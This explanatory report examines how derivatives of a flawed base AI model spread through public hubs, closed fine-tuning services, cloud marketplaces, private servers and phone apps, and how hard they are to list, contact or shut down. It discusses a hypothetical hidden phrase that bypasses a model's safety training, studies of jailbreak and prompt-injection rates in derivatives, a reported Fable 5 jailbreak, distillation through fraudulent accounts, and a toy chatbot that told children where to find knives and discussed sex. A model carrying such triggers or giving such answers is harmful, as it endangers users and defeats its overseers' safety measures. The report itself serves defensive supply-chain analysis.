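# Derivatives of a flawed AI model that public hubs do not show: private fine-tunes, hosted endpoints and embedded models

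## What a model hub records and what it leaves out

A base model is a trained AI model that people use as the starting point for other models. Training one from scratch takes a great deal of data and computing power, so an organisation that wants a model for reading insurance claims or drafting hospital letters usually adapts an existing one, producing a derivative of the base model. When somebody finds a flaw in the base model, such as a hidden phrase that switches off its safety behaviour, the derivatives may have the same flaw, and the people running them may not know. Someone then has to find the derivatives, but many never appear in the obvious place to look, a model hub, which is a public website where developers publish and download models. The largest hub, Hugging Face, held more than 3 million public models at the end of November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026),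 a Chinese news account of the hub's autumn report.

### How one model comes from another

The core of a model is its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model.

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual ways of making one model from another. Fine-tuning continues the training on new data, which changes the weights. An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small file of extra weights that works only with the base model. Compression makes a model smaller, either by storing each weight less precisely (quantization, say from 16 bits down to 4) or by removing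 parts that contribute little (pruning). Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. An unchanged copy running inside somebody else's product also counts as a derivative, because it inherits everything. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. The small model may pick up some of the large one's faults, but it is not a derivative in the strict sense because no weights pass between them.

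How much of a flaw survives depends on how the derivative was made. In *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 105 parent-and-child pairs from Hugging Face for hallucination (fluent falsehoods), jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its safety rules) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text a model is processing). Lightweight fine-tuning with adapters left the parent's weaknesses roughly unchanged, while standard fine-tuning made them worse. Heavy quantization tended to raise the rates of hallucination and jailbreaks, especially at 2 bits per weight. Merged models landed near the extreme of one parent instead of averaging the two. A deliberately planted trigger might survive better or worse than these general weaknesses, so a particular derivative has to be found and tested to know whether it has the flaw.

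### Where the family tree comes from

Every model on Hugging Face has its own repository, a folder of files with a web page. The page's text comes from a file called the model card, which opens with a short block of structured entries. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, the uploader enters the parent model's identifier in the base_model entry, or several identifiers if the model is a merge. The hub's software infers whether the child is a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized version or a merge, and the uploader can correct the label. The parent then appears on the child's page, and visitors can filter the hub for all models whose cards list a given parent. Across generations, these links form the base model's family tree, or hub lineage.

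Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, reconstructed family trees for 1.86 million models. One of their examples starts from Granite 3.1, a language model by IBM, and contains 147 models over five generations. Granite 3.1 has eighteen direct children, of which five are fine-tunes and the rest are quantized versions. Only two of the eighteen have children of their own, and most of the models in the tree descend from those two.

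Each link in a tree like this exists because somebody, or the software they used to upload, filled in one line of a text file called the model card. Hugging Face does not require that line, and its *LLM Course documentation* tells newcomers that the card itself is optional. Laufer and colleagues found a card on only 67% of models. Recording a link does not involve comparing the child's weights with the parent's. Sometimes a third party adds a missing link. In *add base model metadata*, a Hugging Face employee with the username davanstrien proposed the entry for somebody else's repository "to expose links between the models", and another user accepted the change.

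In ordinary software, by contrast, package managers such as npm and Maven, which fetch the components a program needs, record dependencies automatically, as Ajibode and colleagues point out. A program that relies on an outside library has to name it somewhere or the build fails. A fully fine-tuned model can run without naming its parent because it already contains the parent's weights, somewhat altered.

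### How much of the tree is missing

The largest count of the base_model field comes from a February 2026 licensing audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026). Its authors collected the metadata of all 1,922,385 models that were public on Hugging Face on 8 August 2025 and found a base_model tag on 568,496 of them, or 29.6%. Only 7.1% had a named training dataset. Six weeks earlier, Chen and colleagues had crawled the same hub and extracted 540,838 dependency relations from 1,817,398 models, which is nearly the same proportion. This agreement is expected because both teams read the same field, and it doesn't show that uploaders fill the field in when they should.

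Some of the 70% of models on the hub with a blank parent field are base models, which were trained from scratch and have no parent to enter, so the share with a hidden parent is lower than 70%. Finding out what a blank field usually means requires checking a set of these models one at a time.

Chen and colleagues drew 378 models at random from the most-downloaded tenth of text-generation models. Two of the researchers checked each model's parentage against developers' websites, code repositories and their own knowledge of the field. Of the 201 models that declared no parent, they found that 79 did have one, and they found none for the other 122. Where an uploader had declared a parent, the entry was wrong in only 5 of 177 cases (97.2% precision). The field is therefore reliable when filled in, but it captures only 68.5% of actual derivatives.

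That 68.5% may well be too high. The reviewers worked largely from documentation, so they would have missed any parent that nobody had written down. Their sample also covers popular text models, and obscure uploads could be documented better or worse. If the same share of blanks held across the whole hub, the August 2025 figures would imply about half a million undeclared derivatives, but a sample of 378 popular models cannot support an estimate of that size.

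Most of the omissions do not look like attempts to deceive. Google's own gemma-2b-it lacked a link to the model it came from. None of the hub's four categories covers a plain change of file format, so people who upload converted models either leave the relation out or choose a wrong label. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who build software with them, and found that time pressure and technical complexity contribute to incomplete documentation. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the software builders traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent.

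A single missing parent entry can hide more derivatives of a flawed model than the percentages suggest. If a fine-tune of the flawed model doesn't declare its parent, every model built on that fine-tune also drops out of the tree, even if its own card is complete. Chen and colleagues put the average chain at six steps and found one of 40. Deleting a model also breaks the chain. In an average week of spring 2025, owners removed 127 models that served as a base for others, which left 528 models further down untraceable.

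Even declared derivatives are hard to count. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, had more than 113,000 derivatives, or more than 200,000 counting every model tagged Qwen. The hub's August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, put the number at 151,448. That same week, Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000. Alibaba may have used a looser definition or counted models on other sites. Either way, the number of derivatives to check for a flaw affecting the whole Qwen family is uncertain by a factor of two.

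### Undeclared and never listed

All of these figures concern models that are on the hub. An undeclared derivative has public weights, but its page does not list its parent model. Anyone can download the file and examine it, and tests can often identify the parent. A never-listed derivative has no public page where a parent could be declared, and outsiders have no file to examine. A company may have trained it on its own machines, rented it through a cloud, or built it into an app. Better metadata on the hub would add undeclared models to the tree, but not never-listed ones.

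Hub statistics cannot measure how many derivatives were never listed. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that Hugging Face included a caveat with its August figures that hub activity does not measure private deployments or use through an API, which lets a program call a model on another company's servers. Download logs are also weak evidence, since one download can lead to no derivatives or to fifty.

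Private repositories fall between the two groups. An owner can switch a repository from public to private at any time. Hugging Face's *Repository Settings* page explains that other users then no longer find it in searches, get a "not found" error at its address and cannot copy its files. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, an organisation can also make its new repositories private by default or require them to be private. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue (2026), wrote in May that half of the models and datasets stored on Hugging Face were private and that the share was rising. He gave no separate figure for models, but if the same share held for them, the hub would contain about as many private models as public ones, and an unknown number of the private ones would be derivatives.

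Neither the public nor the developer of the base model can see a derivative in a private repository, just as they can't see one on a hospital's own server. But Hugging Face has the files in its private repositories. ConductAtlas, a site that analyses privacy policies and similar documents, reads the company's policy as allowing it to access those repositories in certain circumstances. Hugging Face could therefore, in principle, search the private model cards for the name of a flawed parent and write to the owners. That search might not find much, because someone who keeps a model private has even less reason to fill in the card.

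### A flawed model and six derivatives

To keep the varieties apart, suppose a developer trains a base model, B, and publishes its weights. The developer also sells access to B and fine-tunes it for paying customers, and other companies offer B on their own servers. A year later, a researcher discovers that a certain phrase in a prompt bypasses B's safety training. By then, B's derivatives include these six.

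| Derivative | Operator | Where the weights are |
|---|---|---|
| Hub upload | A hobbyist who fine-tuned B to write fiction and published the result | On a public hub |
| Fine-tune on the developer's own service | An insurer that had B trained on its claims letters | On the developer's servers |
| Custom model in a cloud marketplace | A bank that adapted B through a cloud company's catalogue | On the cloud company's servers |
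| Model at an inference provider | A provider that runs B and sells access, and a travel site that calls it | On the provider's servers |
| Private fine-tune | A hospital that downloaded B and trained it on discharge notes | On the hospital's servers |
| Model inside a phone app | The maker of a note-taking app with a compressed copy of B | On every user's phone |

Three questions need separate answers for each derivative of B. Who can name it on a complete list of B's derivatives, rather than guess that something like it exists? Who can reach its operator? Who can change it or stop it from running? The answers determine whether the developer can list what customers make through its own service, whether anyone can list what is made from the published weights, and whether a list would be enough.

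If a hobbyist uploads a derivative to a public hub and fills in the base_model field, anyone can list it among the flawed model's derivatives in a few minutes. If the field is blank, someone has to suspect that the upload is a derivative and test it.

Hobbyists who publish models can be hard to reach, even though their model pages are public. To recruit for a survey, Ajibode and colleagues identified 90,351 accounts that had published language models on Hugging Face. By following links to profiles on GitHub, a site for sharing code, they obtained usable email addresses for 5,981, or 6.6%. They wrote to 697 of these people, and 50 took part. A security warning would presumably get more attention than an academic questionnaire, and the sender could also leave a message on the model's page, but many uploaders are identified only by a username.

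The hobbyist can replace or delete the fiction model, and Hugging Face can take its page down, but B's developer can do none of these. The developer can publish a corrected B and link to it from the old B's page using the hub's new_version field, though Chen and colleagues found that field in use on about 0.1% of repositories. The correction would not change the hobbyist's weights, which are a separate copy made before anyone knew about the phrase, or any copies of the fiction model that other people have already downloaded.

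## Closed fine-tuning services, where the developer holds the list

The insurer in the table used a closed fine-tuning service. In such a service, the developer of a base model trains a version for a customer, keeps the weights on its own servers and lets the customer send requests to the model. The hobbyist's fiction model can be copied anywhere, but the insurer never receives a copy of its model, and the developer has a record of how it made that model. The claim that the developer of a closed model can list every derivative is based on this record.

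OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service to customers in stages, but its published documentation still describes how a job runs from start to finish.

### How a fine-tuning job runs

The customer first collects examples of the behaviour it wants. For the insurer, these might be policyholders' questions paired with good replies. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide gives a minimum of ten examples and recommends starting with 50. The customer puts them in a text file, one per line, and uploads the file.

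The customer then creates a job by choosing the training file, a training method and a base model, which can be one of OpenAI's own models or one the customer fine-tuned earlier. If the customer gives only a general name, the service fills in a dated version. In an example in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning* reference, the request specifies gpt-4o-mini and the resulting record contains gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18. The date matters because a developer can release several versions under one name, and a flaw may affect only some of them.

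OpenAI trains the model and stores it on its own servers. After each pass through the training data, it also saves a checkpoint, which is a complete copy of the model. The last three checkpoints remain available to the customer, so one job can produce more than one usable derivative. When training ends, the customer receives the new model's name and uses it in requests, as with any other OpenAI model. The customer never downloads the weights.

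The service keeps a record of each job. In OpenAI's *Jobs* reference, these are the fields that tie a derivative to its base and its customer:

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| model | The base model that the job started from |
| fine_tuned_model | The name of the resulting model, blank until training finishes |
| organization_id | The customer account that owns the job |
| training_file | The identifier of the uploaded examples |
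| fine_tuning_job_id | In each checkpoint's own record, the job that produced it |

OpenAI's fine-tuning service records the correct base model for each job, because a customer must name a model to start the job and the same system both trains that model and records its name. On Hugging Face, an uploader can leave the parent model's name blank or get it wrong.

To find the derivatives of a flawed version, the developer would search for every job that started from it and list the resulting models and checkpoints. Some customers will have fine-tuned those models again, so the developer would search for jobs that started from any model or checkpoint on the list, add the results, and repeat until nothing new turned up. Each job's organization_id would identify the account to contact.

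### Safety checks before deployment

Some services test a new fine-tune before the customer can use it. OpenAI scores each finished model in 13 categories, including threats, instructions for self-harm and sexual content involving minors. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories it failed.

Microsoft also fine-tunes OpenAI's models for customers of its Azure cloud. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm: a scan of the training data before the job starts and a simulated conversation with the model after the job ends. Customers cannot change the thresholds. Microsoft keeps only the verdict, deployable or not deployable, so an investigator who later suspected a flaw would have to test the model again.

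The verdicts can be inconsistent. A customer who posted *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* on OpenAI's forum had trained twice on the same data with the same settings, and the second model failed checks that the first had passed. A reply attributed this to a problem that OpenAI had since fixed. This is one customer's account, but there is also broader evidence. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) used 150 checkpoints, made from two base models and two datasets, to test whether safety scores stay the same when a model answers the same questions again, or when the training differs only in its random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run. Fine-tuning made the scores less consistent, so a single pass is weak evidence that a fine-tune is safe.

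These checks would probably miss the flaw in B because they look for broad kinds of harmful output, and B misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular phrase that no tester knew about. But once the researcher reports the phrase, the developer can add it to the checks and run them on every fine-tune it hosts. OpenAI's *Safety checks* guide states that the company already runs safety checks on all its fine-tuned models, so this would extend an existing process. Testing the hospital's private copy for the phrase would require the hospital's help.

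### Whether the list is complete

The argument that a developer can enumerate the derivatives of a closed model has four premises:

1. Every derivative comes from a job on the fine-tuning service.
2. Every job record names the base model.
3. The weights never leave the service.
4. The developer runs the service and can search its records.

If all four are true, searching the records produces the complete list. This can only work for a model whose weights the developer has never released. It fails for B because the developer also published the weights, and the hospital and the note-taking app got their copies from that release.

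Developers also make derivatives of their own models. OpenAI sells variants of its general models specialised for chat, programming and research, and its staff presumably make these without opening a customer fine-tuning job. A search of customers' job records alone might therefore miss them, even though OpenAI knows they exist.

Theft of the weights would do more damage, because the thief could fine-tune the model and run the results anywhere. The developer would have no more chance of listing those derivatives than if it had published the weights itself. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, notes that US companies have invested heavily in security to prevent such thefts. But if one succeeded, the job records would not show it, and a developer that had not noticed the breach would still believe its list was complete.

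Distillation, the training of one model to imitate another, does not require stealing weights. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported that three Chinese companies had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose, according to CNAS. In one case, a network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. These figures cover only the campaigns that developers detected and disclosed.

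The imitating models contain none of Claude's weights, so they are not derivatives, and their absence does not make the developer's list incomplete. One could object that this definition excludes models that may have the same flaw, which harms people however it spread. The objection has some force when the flaw shows up in ordinary answers, since the second model learns from those. A flaw that appears only after a secret phrase is less likely to spread this way, because the saved answers would rarely include an example of it. Keeping the two groups separate is also useful in practice, because a job record can establish that a fine-tune contains the flawed weights, whereas only testing can establish whether an imitator has learned the flaw.

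The gap exists even when the developer hosts both models. OpenAI's guide suggests that customers collect good answers from a large model such as GPT-4.1 and use them to fine-tune a smaller one such as GPT-4.1 mini. The job record then correctly lists GPT-4.1 mini as the base, but has no field for the model that generated the training data. OpenAI could try to match the training file against the large model's past answers, but it stores those for only 30 days by default.

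The premise most likely to be false in everyday business is that the developer runs the service. When a customer fine-tunes an OpenAI model on Azure, Microsoft runs the job. The customer can then copy the resulting model to another region or subscription, and Muralidharan (2025), in *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Fine-tuning*, explains that the copy survives if the customer deletes the original. Even a perfect search of OpenAI's own records could miss both models unless Microsoft had told OpenAI about them. The claim should therefore be only that the company running a closed fine-tuning service can list the derivatives made on it, whether or not that company developed the model.

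### What happens when a base model retires

Outsiders cannot search a developer's job records to see whether the list exists, but they can watch how the developer retires a base model, when it has to deal with every fine-tune of that model at once.

Under its current rules, OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models on the same schedule as their base models. It posts the dates and also emails customers who are actively using an affected model. On 14 October 2026 it gave notice that GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini would shut down on 14 January 2027. Customers' fine-tunes of those models are due to shut down the same day.

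This shows that OpenAI can stop the derivatives, but it is weaker evidence that it can list them, because a server could refuse every request to a fine-tune of GPT-4o without anyone drawing up a list. The emails are better evidence, since OpenAI has to work out which accounts use a model before it can write to them. One customer posted the text of such an email, from 2026, on the company's forum under the title *Deprecation notice*. A customer that made a fine-tune and then left it idle might not get an email, although the fine-tuning job would still have produced a record.

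OpenAI can also retire a model's fine-tunes on a different date from the model itself. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed two old models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, as closing on 28 September and their fine-tuned versions as closing on 23 October. Under that schedule, customers would still be able to use the fine-tuned versions for 25 days after the originals closed. Withdrawing a flawed base model therefore does not necessarily withdraw everything made from it. On Azure, base models and their fine-tuned versions have different retirement schedules as a matter of policy, according to Microsoft's *Model retirements* page.

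OpenAI reserves the right to retire models faster than usual for safety or compliance reasons. It normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, while preview models may get only a couple of weeks. The January closures, which cover four widely known models and all their fine-tunes, come with three months' notice. These appear to be generally available models, which should have had six, and neither the retirement page nor OpenAI's *Changelog* explains the difference.

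Some customers may be able to keep a retired model running on dedicated capacity, arranged through OpenAI's sales team. If OpenAI retired a model because of a dangerous flaw, it would have to refuse those requests or repair the model first.

The three questions have fairly good answers in the insurer's case. The developer can identify the insurer's model, write to the insurer's account and switch the model off. Switching it off might leave the insurer unable to answer claims, so a repair would be better. The job record includes the training file's identifier, the method, the settings and the random seed, so the developer could in principle correct B and run the same job again. The result would not be identical, because the starting weights would have changed, but it might be close enough to use. OpenAI's retirement rules do not include such a rerun. OpenAI instead directs customers to a newer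 model and advises them to compare its answers with the old one's before switching.

### The end of self-serve fine-tuning at OpenAI

Customers who lose a fine-tune will soon be unable to make another on OpenAI's platform. The company is closing self-serve fine-tuning, the kind that customers set up for themselves, in three steps:

| Date | Who can no longer start a job |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model |
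| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 6 January 2027 | Everyone else |

Existing fine-tunes keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. In the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a customer who quoted the announcement guessed that the company wanted to save money and complained that the decision made its services much less appealing.

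Unless OpenAI makes exceptions, few self-serve fine-tunes of its text models will still be running on its own platform by the end of January 2027. OpenAI's guide lists three base models for supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. The company scheduled the nano fine-tunes to close in October 2026. The other two models close on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last date for new jobs.

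The list of derivatives will then still be complete, but it will have few entries. Tracing flaws will depend on where the customers go. Some will use a newer model as it is and put their instructions in the prompt, which creates no derivative. If that model is flawed, the developer can correct it in one place for everyone.

Others will look for another closed service. In January 2024, Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as offering fine-tuning or having announced plans to. That list is almost three years old, and OpenAI's withdrawal is a reason not to rely on it. Microsoft, at least, still offers fine-tuning, since its *Transparency note* for Azure still covers fine-tuning on labelled examples, rewards and people's preferences.

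The remaining customers may download open weights and train their own models, which nobody else can list. There are no public figures for how many will choose each route. If a substantial share choose open weights, companies could have as many specialised models as before, but fewer of them would appear on any complete list.

### Models and the products built on them

Even with a complete list of fine-tunes, the developer would not know where people use them. Suppose the search for B's derivatives returns the insurer's job. The record leads to a customer account, and CNAS lists an email address, a credit card and a billing address among the identity details a developer can see. These details don't show whether the model drafts letters for staff to check or talks directly to policyholders on a website.

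Customers can attach up to 16 labels of their own to a fine-tuning job. One of these could hold a product's name, but the labels are optional. OpenAI also encourages customers to send a safety identifier with each request, a code that stands for the person using the product. This lets OpenAI block one abusive user without cutting off the whole customer, but the identifier is also optional and doesn't identify the product.

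A single entry in the developer's list of models could represent a dozen applications. Microsoft recommends a design in which a company fine-tunes a model in a central "hub" and then deploys it to separate "spokes", each with its own endpoint, for different parts of the business.

In 2025, a teddy bear called Kumma showed how this can matter. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys with built-in chatbots and talked to them. Kumma, made by the Singapore company FoloToy, told the testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual topics at length. The New York Times reported that the bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o (*FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*, 2025). FoloToy seems to have used GPT-4o without fine-tuning it, so Kumma was a product built on a base model,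 not a derivative. But a toy running on a fine-tune would have been just as hard to spot, because a fine-tune's job record identifies its owner only by account.

OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access after PIRG published its findings, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). PIRG announced the suspension on 14 November, according to CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025), and FoloToy told PIRG that it had stopped selling all its products while it carried out a safety audit. OpenAI told The New York Times that it monitors use of its models to protect minors. Its monitoring may have detected signs of a problem earlier, but the suspension became public only after outsiders had bought FoloToy's teddy bear and questioned it.

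OpenAI could act within days once it knew which customer to act against, but keeping its models out of the toys was harder. AFP reported that Kumma was soon back on sale and, according to FoloToy's website, now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. In December, FoloToy's chief executive told NBC News that the company's toys ran partly on GPT-5, but OpenAI replied that FoloToy was still banned. *AI toys for kids* (2025), a blog post that quotes the NBC report, adds that another toymaker, Alilo, named ChatGPT on its packaging although OpenAI had no such customer. Either toymaker could have used OpenAI's models through someone else's account, such as a reseller's, or could have been wrong about what its toys contained. OpenAI said it was investigating Alilo, which suggests that its customer records were not enough to establish whether Alilo's toys used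 its models.

A developer could narrow the gap by asking customers what they are building. PIRG later tried signing up with several AI companies as a developer. Futurism's *Model Behavior* reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, and that only Anthropic asked about the intended use and whether the product was for minors. The testers still managed to build a simulated AI teddy bear for children on Anthropic's platform, as they did on Google's and OpenAI's, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. If a flaw that endangers children came to light, a developer that had asked at sign-up could search its accounts for toys, provided that customers had answered truthfully and had not changed their products since.

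## Cloud model marketplaces, where the list is split between companies

The bank in the table got B through a cloud company it already used, without dealing with B's developer. It picked B from the company's catalogue and had the company train a version on the bank's own data. In such a catalogue, called a model marketplace, a cloud company offers models from many developers and runs them on its own servers. Amazon's is Bedrock, Microsoft's is Foundry, and Google's is the Model Garden in Vertex AI. The insurer's developer has one set of records that connects the flawed model to its customers, whereas in a marketplace that information is split between the developer and the cloud company.

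### Three ways a model gets into a cloud

A cloud company can offer a closed model under an agreement with its developer. According to Amazon's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic and Cohere sell their own models on Bedrock, and customers accept those developers' terms. Microsoft itself sells OpenAI's models on Azure. In both cases, the developer has delivered the model to the cloud company and knows which clouds have it.

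A cloud company can also host a copy of an open-weight model. On Bedrock, AWS sells Alibaba's Qwen models, DeepSeek's models and Google's Gemma. Customers buy from AWS and agree to follow the model's licence. The developer doesn't have to take part, though it can read the public catalogue. If Google found a flaw in Gemma, Amazon, a competitor, would hold the list of Bedrock customers using it.

Finally, customers can rent machines from the cloud and load their own weights. The cloud company knows who is paying and for how much computing power, but it may not know which model is running, since the customer can give the file any name. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* describes a similar option for models already in Microsoft's catalogue, called "managed compute", in which Microsoft puts the weights on virtual machines reserved for one customer,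 who manages the machines. Customers can also download some models and run them wherever they like.

| Arrangement | What the cloud company knows | What the upstream developer knows | What the customer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud offers a closed model | Which accounts use or fine-tune it | Which clouds have it, and sometimes usage totals or customers' contact details | Which model it chose and what it uses it for |
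| The cloud hosts an open model | Which accounts use or fine-tune it | That the model is in the catalogue | Which model it chose and what it uses it for |
| The customer loads its own weights | Who rents the machines, but not necessarily what runs on them | Usually nothing | Where the weights came from, if its staff kept a record |

### How Bedrock keeps developers and customers apart

Amazon designed Bedrock so that model developers cannot see what customers do with their models. AWS's *Data protection* explains that the Bedrock team owns and operates a separate "model deployment account" for each developer in every region. When a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the software for running and training it into that account. The developer has no access to the account, so it cannot read the logs, the customers' prompts or the model's answers.

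When a customer fine-tunes a model, AWS creates a private copy for that customer alone, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI*.

Suppose the bank made its model this way. AWS knows that the bank has a fine-tune of B, but has no reason to think anything is wrong with it. The developer learns from the researcher which phrase bypasses B's safety training and which versions are affected, but doesn't know that the bank's model exists. To warn the bank, the developer has to tell AWS which versions are affected, and AWS has to look up the accounts that use or have tuned them and write to their owners. If either company doesn't do this, the bank will have to learn of the flaw from the news.

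AWS could warn customers about a defective model through the email addresses on their accounts. It already writes to those addresses when its systems detect possible misuse, and it may suspend customers who don't reply, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

The separation might be less strict for customers' names than for their prompts. AWS's description of the deployment accounts covers logs, prompts and answers, but a developer could learn who its customers are in other ways. For example, some customers ask to use certain models without data retention. AWS considers these requests one account at a time "in coordination with the model provider", according to AWS's *Data retention*, so the developer presumably learns who at least some of those customers are.

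### What developers can learn about customers

In June 2026, AWS announced that anyone using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock had to agree to let their prompts and answers leave AWS and be shared with Anthropic, which required 30 days' retention and human review. Anthropic wanted the data to detect patterns of misuse that a single conversation would not reveal. The requirement lasted a few days.

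The reaction showed how much some customers value the separation. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher quoted in InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), argued that Bedrock's whole value was its neutral position between companies and model developers. A German customer called the change a deal breaker, and another customer pointed out that their company could not legally share health data without a further agreement.

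AWS has since dropped the sharing. According to its November documentation, AWS keeps prompts and answers for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days and does any human review itself. The old sharing setting still exists, but AWS now calls it "legacy" and no longer passes anything to developers under it.

Once AWS knew the phrase involved in a flaw like B's, it could in principle search the past month's retained prompts to see who had used it. AWS keeps this data to detect abuse and might not be willing or permitted to use it for anything else. For an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8, AWS normally keeps no prompts, so it would have nothing to search.

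But a developer can warn customers without seeing their prompts if it has their contact details. For models that Microsoft hosts and charges for by use, Microsoft doesn't give developers the prompts or answers, but it may give them customers' contact information and usage volumes so that they "can contact customers regarding the model". If the bank had used such a model, the developer might be able to write to it directly. However, Microsoft doesn't promise to send every developer a full and current customer list, and the details might not show which customers have fine-tuned the model.

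A developer may therefore know more or less about a customer depending on where the customer bought the model. According to Microsoft, when a company uses Claude through Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic itself processes the prompts and may receive the company's contact details. If the same company used Claude Opus 4.8 through Bedrock, Anthropic would not see its prompts.

### What the contracts provide for

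The customer terms on Bedrock give developers some rights that would help them warn customers. Anthropic's terms, as published by AWS, require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the service. But Anthropic can only ask customers it knows about. The terms also let Anthropic send notices to the address a customer has given it directly, which is little use if the customer has given its address only to AWS.

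Cohere's terms are better suited to a marketplace. Cohere receives usage data from the cloud company, including volumes, and can send notices to the address in a customer's cloud account or through the marketplace. It can also require the cloud company to suspend a customer, but only for unpaid fees or a breach of the terms, which would not cover a bank that unknowingly fine-tuned a flawed model. Cohere has no duty to support versions older than its two most recent updates, so a customer with an old fine-tune might get a warning but no fix.

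Neither set of terms requires AWS to forward a warning about a flaw, or to tell the developer which customers have fine-tuned its model. These are agreements between developers and customers, so they wouldn't necessarily impose such duties on AWS. AWS's own contracts with Anthropic and Cohere might, but the customer terms don't mention any.

A developer can have rights against customers without being the seller. Microsoft says Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, can enforce its terms directly against customers who use its models on Microsoft Foundry. Customers who build one of these models into an app must also get the app's users to accept similar terms. Black Forest Labs can therefore act against a customer it has identified, but this right does not by itself let it identify every customer.

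### Switching off a model without a list

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The order applied even to Anthropic's non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic decided it had to disable both models for everyone, three days after Fable 5 went on sale.

Anthropic believed the order concerned a jailbreak that would let people use Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. It called the reported weakness narrow and disagreed that it justified recalling the model. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), AWS said the same evening that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions".

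So a developer that sells through a cloud can ask for a flawed model to be withdrawn without knowing the customers' names. But Fable 5 is an easy case, because it had been on sale for three days and a government order gave both companies a strong reason to act quickly. The case also doesn't show what would happen to customers' fine-tunes of a model that had been on sale for two years.

### Two end dates for GPT-4o

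OpenAI's GPT-4o is one such model. OpenAI will close its customers' fine-tunes of GPT-4o together with the base model, but Microsoft plans to keep the fine-tunes on Azure running for a year after the base model closes there. The OpenAI dates below are from November 2026, and the Microsoft dates are from Microsoft's published schedule as it stood in June.

| Model and company | Base model closes | Fine-tunes close |
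|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version), OpenAI | 14 January 2027 | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version), Microsoft | 1 October 2026 | 1 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1, OpenAI | 14 January 2027 | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4.1, Microsoft | 14 October 2026 | 14 October 2027 |

If neither company changes its plans, fine-tunes of the August 2024 version will run on Azure for 260 days after OpenAI shuts down its own. Microsoft's existing fine-tuning customers can also train new ones until at least 1 April 2027, eleven weeks after OpenAI's shutdown.

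Microsoft may have changed its dates since June, as it had already done once that year. In February, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, gave 31 March 2027 as the end date for these fine-tunes. By June, Microsoft had moved it back six months. The post also said that hundreds of customers used fine-tuned versions of the two models, and advertised that from April Microsoft would be the only company still offering to fine-tune them.

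Microsoft first extended support in 2025 because, it said, not every customer could retrain and test a replacement in the few months before GPT-4o's retirement. A bank, for example, would not want to rush to replace a model it relies on. But the extension also gives a flaw in the old model more time to do harm.

Suppose that in February 2027 a researcher finds a dangerous flaw in the August 2024 version. Hundreds of Microsoft's customers could still be running fine-tunes with the flaw, even though OpenAI could truthfully announce that it had already retired the model and every fine-tune on its own platform. A reader of that announcement might wrongly conclude that nobody was at risk. Outsiders would also find it harder to test for the flaw, because they could no longer send prompts to the original model on either company's standard service. They would need help from OpenAI, Microsoft or a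 customer with a working fine-tune.

These are routine retirement dates, and both companies might act much faster in an emergency. Microsoft would still have to turn off its fine-tunes separately, and the published schedules don't show whether OpenAI could require this. Microsoft also says that Azure Government, its separate cloud for US public bodies, will keep the GPT-4.1 base model until 14 October 2027, a year longer than the June schedule for its ordinary cloud.

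### Catalogue entries that outlast their source

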